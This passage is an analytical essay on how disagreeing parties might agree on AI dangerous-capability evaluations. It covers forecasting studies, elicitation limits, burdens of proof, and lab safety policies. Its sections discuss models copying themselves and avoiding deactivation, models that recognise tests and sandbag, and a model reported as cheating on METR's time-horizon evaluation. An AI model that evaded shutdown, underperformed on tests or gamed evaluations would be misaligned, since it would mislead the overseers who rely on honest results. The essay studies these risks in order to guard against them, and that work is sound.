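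Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers who worry about the harms of present systems, such as unfair decisions, had been competing for attention with researchers who worry about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps work together on policies both could support, while leaving their deeper disagreement unresolved.

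Parties with opposed aims may both support mandatory testing because they expect different results. A campaigner may support it because she expects models to fail, and a developer because it expects its own models to pass and wants its rivals to bear the same costs. Neither has to persuade the other, but the first result will disappoint one of them, who will then have less reason to keep supporting the tests.

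How specific the agreement is also matters. Sunstein was mainly interested in people who agree on particular decisions but not on the principles behind them. AI companies and their critics often do the reverse. They agree on a principle, such as that a dangerous model needs adequate safeguards, without defining "dangerous" or "adequate". Such a statement is easy to sign, but it postpones the dispute until somebody has to decide whether a particular model's safeguards are adequate.

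### Sceptics and worriers look for a shared test

Researchers have tried to find tests that people who disagree about AI would accept in advance. The most thorough attempt comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under neutral moderators. Participants had to explain the other side's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their own.

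The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

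They worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a one-hour call with someone from the other group. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
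| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. The groups had understood each other. When the organisers asked for the best arguments on both sides, each group described the other side's case much as that side did.

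As some readers of the study pointed out, the sceptics' failure to change their minds is weaker evidence against the concerned view than it may look, because the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism. Others answered that superforecasters in the earlier tournament had hardly changed their minds either, though nobody had picked them for their views on AI.

Participants in such projects often change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory.

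### How the study scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change the parties' beliefs about the main issue. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each participant's implied estimate of the risk if the answer was no, because a participant's current estimate must equal the average of the "yes" and "no" estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer.

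Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If she would raise her risk estimate to 28% after this happened, she must lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't happen, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20.

Rosenberg and colleagues gave each question two scores. The value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate, so a shocking event scores low if the person thinks it will almost certainly never happen. The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their estimates to be once they know the answer, and it is negative if the answer would drive them apart. Both scores use a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a rise from 15% to 18%. The researchers reported each score as a percentage of the highest possible score,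 which a person would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether dangerous-capability evaluations would lead METR (then called ARC Evals), or a project with similar aims, to conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". One of two versions of this question was the best crux in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The next-best question was the best crux in only seven.

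Nearly every sceptic and many concerned participants would worry more if an evaluation found dangerous capabilities before 2030. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, because the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without producing the abilities they feared.

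### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

For the pair in the middle of the ranking, which the study calls Blake and Yael, the figures were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

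A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would move by several points and Blake would barely move. Any expected narrowing therefore comes from a no, which is more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes and reported that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or by about 5%. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The published figure seems to come from applying the score on the logarithmic scale to the original gap, but both methods give about the same answer.

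The 5% also depends on whose forecast we use. With Blake's 15% chance of a yes, the expected gap is 20.9 points, an 8% reduction. With Yael's 31.5%, it is still 22.7, so by her forecast the test won't bring them any closer on average. Nobody can consistently expect evidence to lower their own estimate, because then they should lower it now. Blake expects Yael to move towards him, while Yael expects no net movement from either. Both could still agree to the test, but Blake has more reason to look forward to the result.

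A low score was likely for other reasons too. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, so a sceptic's expected change in estimate must be small. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. And if one short-term question could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably have found it already.

The questions that each group found most informative barely overlapped. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would come to see more risk. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known AI alignment researchers would come to see less. The median sceptic's estimate would not change if those researchers halved theirs. The median participant in either group saw no value in knowing whether the US government would require testing before release, a requirement that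 would not itself show how the tests will turn out.

Looking for a test that everyone will accept can lead people to a less useful one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that if every theory has to make a prediction about an experiment, the experiment may test something peripheral to all of them. The METR question avoids this problem because it is central to what the concerned group fears. But it was only a modest crux for each group separately, and it came first because both groups gave it some weight.

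### What would count as a yes?

Agreeing on the question would help Blake and Yael little if they later disagreed about the answer. One reader of the study was unsure what the condition about avoiding deactivation meant. It could mean that a model rents computers from several cloud companies and pays them in different ways, so that when someone shuts down one copy, the others start a replacement. It could also mean that a model breaks into secure private computing centres and runs there. The largest models need specialised hardware, and the reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers.

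The participants had noticed the problem themselves. A concerned participant wrote that his forecast would vary "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown. A sceptic thought the abilities might appear in a very weak form. The answers were also unstable. The concerned participants' median forecast of a yes was 40% when participants spent ten minutes on one version of the question, and 25% when they spent about an hour on a slightly different version.

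A yes would also show both that models have the abilities and that evaluators are good enough to catch them. Some concerned participants said the evaluators' success would reassure them more than the models' abilities would alarm them. So people can accept the same finding and change their views in opposite directions, as in Danenberg's example with two linked questions.

In April 2025, Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, 20 groups of tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself without help. The models they tested could rent cloud computers and copy a model's files out of systems with simple protections, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. On 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Black and colleagues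 concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but were improving quickly.

Those models are now old. Mythos Preview has since taken over a simulated company network, which bears on the harder reading of the deactivation condition, but nobody was defending that network or trying to switch the model off. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra concern other abilities. None of these findings is a conclusion that a model can do all three things in the wild, so none would meet the condition as written. An evaluator could plausibly justify a yes on the easier reading well before 2030, but these tests give little support for a yes on the harder one.

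If METR announced a yes on the easier reading, Yael could call the crux settled and Blake could answer that he had meant the harder one. Neither would be lying, because the wording allowed both readings and each had probably pictured different events while forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think better wording would reduce it but not remove it. Parties who want to rely on such a test could also write a few sample reports in advance, some clear and some borderline, and mark each as a yes or a no, so that any disagreement would show up before it could favour anyone.

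### What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

An evaluation can only settle disputes that evidence bears on, so a better test would hardly help if the parties mainly disagreed about morals. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often has AI researchers and executives as guests. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, across 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including those of guests who had never met, to find the premises on which they conflicted.

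For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found 7,526 in which one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. They then looked for root conflicts, the conflicts that would remain even if the guests settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root conflicts | Share expected from how often guests used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
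| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one.

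In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the conflicts were over value judgements, because guests disagreed about what a good human relationship is and whether one with a machine could count. But that debate was small, and the over-representation of value judgements in it wasn't statistically significant.

The podcast is a narrow sample because most of its guests have technical backgrounds. They were also talking to an interviewer, so they may have left out moral views they would have raised against an opponent. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the models fill in premises that a speaker had only implied, and 42.5% of the value judgements were filled in this way. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the later sorting of conflicts. The result is more convincing because the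 forecasting study reached a similar result by a very different method. Its participants had eight weeks to find a moral disagreement, but they differed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people, what goals it would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

This is encouraging for shared evaluations, but less than it sounds, because a dangerous-capability evaluation establishes a current fact, and fewer than a fifth of the root conflicts came from current facts. Evaluations repeated over several years would also provide evidence about forecasts, such as how gradually abilities arrive, but much less about whether society could recover from a failure. The METR crux may have closed so little of the gap partly because Blake could accept that a model can copy itself and still believe that people would stop it.

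The parties may not need to agree on the probability to act together. One sceptic in the forecasting study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.05%, the median member of each group should support it, even though one median estimate is more than a hundred times the other. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, and a precaution undemanding enough for both groups to support may do more for cooperation than another year of argument about the probability. A more demanding measure, such as a long pause in development, is worth taking only at a higher level of risk, so it is more likely to divide them.

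### Keeping the promise after the result

A party can accept a test in advance, accept the result, and still refuse to do what it promised. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example has no power to restrict models itself, so it asks the developer to promise to restrict every model the test flags. Of 1,000 models, the test flags 80 dangerous ones and 90 harmless ones. The developer loses 3 for each harmless model restricted and 1 for each dangerous model released, so it would lose 270 by restricting all 170 and 80 by releasing them. Keeping the promise therefore leaves the developer 190 worse off. The ministry loses 1 for each harmless model restricted and 9 for each dangerous model released, so it would lose 90 if the developer kept the promise and 720 if it released the flagged models, a difference of 630.

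If both measure their costs in the same currency, the ministry could pay the developer 300 for the promise and both would be better off. But if it pays at the start, the developer would gain about 1.1 by breaking the promise each time a model is later flagged. If the ministry instead pays 1.8 for each flagged model that the developer restricts, it spends about the same in total and the developer does better by keeping the promise.

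A company that publishes a voluntary safety commitment is like the developer who was paid at the start. It gains the trust of customers, staff and officials when it announces the commitment, and has to give something up only if a test goes badly. It will lose some trust if it breaks its word, but it can also change the commitment before a result makes it hard to keep.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models, or delay releasing them, if it couldn't meet the safety standards it had set for them. It has revised the policy several times. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. There may be good reasons to think no company can fully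 guard against its own skilled staff. But when a developer changes a standard a week before it applies, outsiders can't tell whether the company learned that the standard was wrong or that the company couldn't meet it.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

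Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while competitors carry on, the field may not slow down much, and the least careful developers will set its direction. Competition can also raise the earlier threshold for restricting a model, C1/(C1 + C2). Suppose that for a company with no close rivals, a needless pause causes a loss of 1 and a missed danger causes a loss of 9. The company should then pause if the probability of danger is above 10%. A close rival might double the loss from a needless pause, because customers would leave, and cut the loss that a pause prevents to 3, because a similar model would appear anyway. The threshold rises to 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. A company that puts the probability at 30% would therefore pause if it had no close rival and continue if it had one, on the same evidence about the same model.

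OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Readers of the framework at least knew about the exception in advance.

A promise to pause only with a significant lead binds neither company when two are level, which is when the race between them is most intense. Each company also judges for itself whether it is ahead. A campaigner who had treated the 2023 promise as a reason to tolerate Anthropic's research could fairly complain that the company had changed the terms after benefiting from her tolerance. Anthropic could answer that a promise it didn't expect to keep would have misled her more, and that she now knows what it is committing to. Both points are fair, but she still lacks the commitment she thought she had. A promise to pause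 if rivals also pause would suit her better, though each company would need a way to check whether the others had paused.

In the revision, Anthropic changed what it would do about a bad result but did not dispute any result. Two months later, it published the virology trial of Mythos Preview and applied the CB-1 protections. A campaigner who no longer believes that Anthropic will pause can still use that trial to argue for a law. She would have lost much more if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but refused to accept any test that triggered it.

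## Negative results and the burden of proof

A promise to restrict dangerous models takes effect only when a test flags one. If the result is negative, the parties still have to decide whether the model lacks the dangerous capability or the evaluators failed to bring it out.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that fails to break into a test system might succeed with better tools. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When Google researchers gave the same model Project Naptime, a set of tools designed for the job, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

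Luca Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes what looks like the opposite asymmetry. He writes that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Someone who can't correct a faulty laboratory protocol can't make a virus, but someone who can correct one on paper may still be unable to use a pipette.

The two claims are compatible, because Righetti starts from the premise that the model can't do the task, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that a failed test establishes this. Passing a test is strong evidence that the model can do the task, but weaker evidence about the world outside the test. If the model fails, the result is good evidence about that world only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well. Neither result shows that harm would follow, since that also depends on whether anyone wants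 to cause it, can get the materials, and gets past the defences.

A negative result is most reassuring when the test is clearly easier than the real threat and the model clearly fails it. Righetti applied these two conditions to OpenAI's o1-preview in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI had concluded from three multiple-choice tests that the model couldn't give novices meaningful help with laboratory work. On a test about faulty protocols, the model scored 81% and experts with internet access about 79%, so the model hadn't clearly failed. On a test about copying and joining DNA, a near-final version scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. That is closer to a clear failure, but the questions may be harder than some of the work a weapon requires. OpenAI was preparing a hands-on laboratory study, but it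 released the model before that study finished.

### The cost of poor elicitation

The test in the earlier example flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, 20 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones get a negative result, so a model with a negative result has a 2.4% probability of being dangerous. Poor elicitation makes the test miss more of the dangerous models. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 10%, on the assumption that poor elicitation doesn't affect it.

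| Dangerous models missed | Probability of danger after a negative result | Decision of a party that restricts above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | Release |
| 40% | 4.7% | Release |
| 60% | 6.9% | Restrict |
| 90% | 10% | Restrict |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so its result doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous.

The party in the table changes its decision when the miss rate passes 43%. If it doesn't know whether the evaluators did a good job (a 20% miss rate) or a poor one (60%), it should restrict the model when it thinks the chance of a poor job is above about 57%. The health ministry from the earlier example, which restricts above 10%, would release the model in either case. Two parties can therefore disagree about the quality of the elicitation without changing what either does.

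### The experimenters' regress

When it does matter, they need a way to tell good elicitation from bad. The sociologist Harry Collins described the difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists had to know which detectors worked. The obvious test was whether a detector gave the correct result, but they disagreed about what the correct result was. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

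The same circularity can appear in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the only sign of competent elicitation is that the capability appears, a campaigner can dismiss any negative result by saying that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi wrote that o1 did so badly on many of OpenAI's tests that he wouldn't take them seriously as assessments. He may have been right, but anyone could make that objection to any surprisingly low score. His complaint that OpenAI had tested a different version of the model from the one it released is a better objection, because it would apply whatever the score had been.

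Physicists tried to test their detectors without relying on the disputed result by feeding in pulses of known energy. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might not resemble those pulses. The philosopher Allan Franklin later argued against Collins that physicists had good reasons, apart from the result itself, to reject Weber's claim. These included the calibration and errors in Weber's analysis. Dangerous-capability evaluations also need checks that don't depend on the disputed score.

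Both sides can start by looking for faults in the test set-up. When the American and British institutes tested o1, it had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. NIST reported that they changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors before scoring the model. A developer and a campaigner can both check whether a model failed because its commands were in the wrong format.

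Evaluators can also calibrate their methods by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then asking a separate team to recover it. If the team fails, its negative results on other models deserve little trust. If it succeeds, a critic can still object, as Weber did, that the planted ability doesn't resemble a natural one. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem with using extra training to bring out an ability. It may work for known software flaws, but nobody has training examples of attacks that no human has thought of.

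Another sign is whether the score stops rising as the evaluators allow the model more tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when the AI Security Institute reached its token limit, so its scores understate what it could do. A score that levels off is more reassuring, though Project Naptime shows that a new method can still raise it.

Letting a sceptic choose the people who do the elicitation is the check most likely to persuade her. A campaigner, for example, could name a team that would get the same access and budget as the developer's evaluators, plus a prize for every ability those evaluators had missed. If her team also found nothing, she could no longer blame the result on a lack of effort. She could still argue that somebody better would have succeeded, but she would then have to say who that is and whether the threat model should include them.

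Barnett and Thiergart argue that the question about misuse can be settled because evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Evaluators may have advantages over an attacker, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. These may be enough against an amateur but not against a government, and evaluators can't easily find out how skilled a government's hackers are. If anyone can download the model, attackers start with almost the same advantages as the evaluators. If the worry is instead that a model will act on its own, it might use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

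### Models that may recognise a test

Most of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and do worse for that reason. This problem differs from ordinary weak elicitation because the same cause can spoil every test at once.

Suppose that one in ten dangerous models recognises tests and always passes as harmless, and the rest behave as before. After three negative results whose errors are otherwise independent, the probability of danger falls from 10% to 1.6%, compared with 0.12% if no model recognised tests. Further negative results from the same kind of test raise the probability again, to 3.1% after ten, because harmless models sometimes set off false alarms and models that recognise the test never do.

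A party that restricts above 5% can still rely on these results, but one that restricts above 1% can't, however many tests the evaluators run. It would need another kind of evidence, and *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests examining a model's internal workings. Researchers could train some models to follow instructions only when someone is watching, then try to tell them from other models that give identical answers. Wasil and colleagues judged that, as of 2024, such research hadn't yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

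### Who has to prove what

Even a careful negative result can leave a probability of danger that one party finds acceptable and another doesn't. A burden of proof is a rule that determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In their review of proposed treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) contrast two such rules. They read Righetti as assuming that policymakers will have to prove that models are dangerous. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) defends the rival rule, under which developers must give affirmative evidence that their models are safe.

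The case for Righetti's rule begins with the harm done when a safe model is judged dangerous. A pause, or strict security around the model, hurts the developer and everyone who would have benefited from the model. Righetti cites the argument that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He therefore wants a test convincing enough to justify such restrictions. In his hypothetical "gold standard", non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would have $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months, and half would have an AI mentor. He wants the parties to agree on such a test in advance.

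This rule gives weight to freedom and to the duty to justify a burden to those who bear it. Righetti doesn't take developers at their word, as his criticism of OpenAI shows. He also recognizes that the main danger of waiting for proof is that a model might become dangerous before anyone has a test good enough to convince decision-makers.

Miotti argues that human extinction can't be reversed, so if a model could cause it, waiting until a test demonstrates the danger may mean waiting too long. He compares AI with nuclear power, where the operator has to show that a reactor is safe enough. He also objects to private companies deciding how much risk to impose on everyone else. His rule gives more weight to avoiding catastrophe, and to the public's claim to a say in the risks it faces, than to the benefits of an earlier release.

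The burden of proof also affects how hard developers try to elicit dangerous capabilities. If a developer can sell a model until someone proves it dangerous, the developer gains from weak elicitation. If the developer has to prove the model safe, a weak test shouldn't satisfy the regulator. But the developer would still choose much of the evidence, so the regulator would need the same independent checks.

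The greatest weakness of Miotti's rule, as he admits, is that AI experts don't know how to show affirmative safety. Until they do, the rule amounts to a ban on the models it covers, and the regulator would not be relying on evaluations, because no result could change its decision. A sceptic who rejected every test short of Righetti's gold standard would have the opposite version of this problem.

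Wasil and colleagues try to make the rule workable by having regulators set a maximum risk for each kind of harm. Their illustrative limit for a major biological threat is 1 in 100,000. They cite the American rule that nuclear reactors should be designed so that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the same shift in the burden of proof and suggests that this shift could encourage developers to release models in phases.

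A limit of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to meet with evaluations alone. If a dangerous model were certain to cause the harm, a developer starting from a 10% prior would need seven independent negative results from the 80%/10% test. Only 48% of harmless models would pass all seven. If some dangerous models recognise tests, as in the example above, no number of negative results would be enough. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable set of components with known failure rates. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations can't currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

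### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that came closest to Righetti's gold standard. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants got goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

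The researchers' preregistered main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved this, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

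A non-significant result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if it made no difference. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to only about 40%. The actual counts are somewhat more informative. They are about 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, if we give each hypothesis the overall success rate that best fits the counts, and they would lower the probability of a doubling to about 30%.

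Other results leaned in favor of AI. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices or more than doubled their chance of success. The estimate suggests that the large effects some people feared are unlikely, but the researchers chose the model after seeing the results.

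The trial also shows how people can argue about elicitation without getting stuck in Collins's circle. A critic can argue that the novices used the models badly, because 40% of them never uploaded an image and a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. A defender can answer that participants who uploaded more images, or used the models more heavily, did no better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which limited their help with another task. Both sides can check these arguments in the logs, because they concern what the participants and models did.

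The negative result is only moderately reassuring by Righetti's two conditions. The test was easier in some ways than what a real attacker would face, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into a single project. It was harder in others, because the participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for help. A terrorist might also recruit someone who has already worked in a laboratory. Finally, the internet group did almost as badly as it could have, so the trial had little power to show that AI made no difference.

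### How people read the trial

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reported no significant advantage on the main measure but a positive trend. A member of the team, writing for METR (2026), concluded that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores. The same writer warned that the trial might underestimate what people could do with the models in the real world, and that policymakers shouldn't rely on it alone.

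The Forecasting Research Institute measured how much the result changed people's minds. Before the trial ended, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Respondents also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

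After learning the result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together, though respondents had also seen one another's forecasts. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. These respondents relied on the trial in forming their beliefs, because they would have responded differently to a different result.

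Someone who thought the trial was too reassuring could point to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. The two results don't conflict, since a person can find the right answer on a screen and still contaminate a cell culture. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, called the laboratory trial and another preprint from the same month the most rigorous attempts yet to study the risk by experiment.

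The trial showed neither danger nor safety, so it doesn't justify a burdensome restriction under Righetti's rule or a release under Miotti's. The two sides can accept every number in it and still reach opposite conclusions. A large effect would have moved Righetti's side much further than Miotti's, which already wanted to restrict such models. To rely on the next trial, Miotti's side would have to say which result, together with what other evidence, would be enough for a release.

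The age of the models is also a problem for both, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, each at a cost similar to this one's $1.9 million, and using benchmarks in between. The post grants that this works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once people have downloaded a model.

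### Acting on doubt

Developers sometimes act before a test settles whether a model has a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter controls. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began a limited release.

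OpenAI thus let doubt justify stricter controls but didn't let even a finding of danger stop the release. This can be consistent, because a minor precaution is worth taking at a lower probability of danger than a burdensome one. The developer in the earlier example monitors users when the probability of danger exceeds 17% but withholds the model only above 75%. It could fairly require opponents of monitoring to show that the model is safe, and opponents of release to show that it is dangerous. Miotti would reply that the company is weighing harms that fall mostly on other people.

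Nobody can rule out danger from a capable model with certainty, so "cannot rule out" conveys very little if taken literally. Its meaning depends on how improbable the danger would have to be for OpenAI to consider it ruled out, and that threshold is unstated. The later finding that Astra was Critical supports OpenAI's caution in this case. To judge how reliable such warnings are, outsiders would need to know how many proved unfounded.

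Anthropic has treated its two biological thresholds differently. After mixed results for Mythos Preview, it applied the protections for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, without being sure that the model had the relevant ability. Screening for dangerous content sometimes blocks legitimate scientific questions, but that is a much smaller loss than withholding a model.

Doubt hasn't had the same effect with CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still concluded that it hadn't crossed the threshold.

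To require more evidence for CB-2 than for CB-1, Anthropic has to hold that the loss from a needless restriction rises by a larger factor than the harm from a missed danger. The probability at which a developer should restrict depends only on the ratio of that loss to that harm, so it doesn't change if both rise tenfold. A far greater loss from restricting is therefore not enough to justify a heavier burden of proof for CB-2, because a novel weapon could also do far more harm than a known one.

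Anthropic may instead think that the chance of CB-2 ability is still very low. If Anthropic published a range for that probability and the result that would have changed the verdict, a campaigner could see whether she disagrees with Anthropic about the evidence or about how much doubt is acceptable.

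## Trusting an evaluator whose work cannot be repeated

If Anthropic published a range for the probability that Mythos 5 has CB-2 ability, a campaigner would still have to decide whether to believe it. She couldn't rerun the tests, because Anthropic doesn't let the public use a version of the model without safeguards, and evaluators keep many test questions secret.

She has more options when anyone can download the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's past assessments. Three from 2025, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement. Another laboratory with enough computing power could run similar tests on the same models.

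For closed models, most parties can rely only on what the evaluator reports. How far they can trust the report depends on the evaluator's competence, honesty, access to the model and the company's records, and freedom to publish what it finds.

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on all four. METR (2026) noticed that the model was cheating and wrote that none of its three time horizons was a robust measurement. A less competent evaluator might have published the highest. OpenAI gave METR the raw text of the model's reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model. Even so, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

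OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it reported changing no conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. If a developer can block unfavourable conclusions, an honest evaluator and a dishonest one may publish the same favourable reports.

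### Biases that a reader can correct

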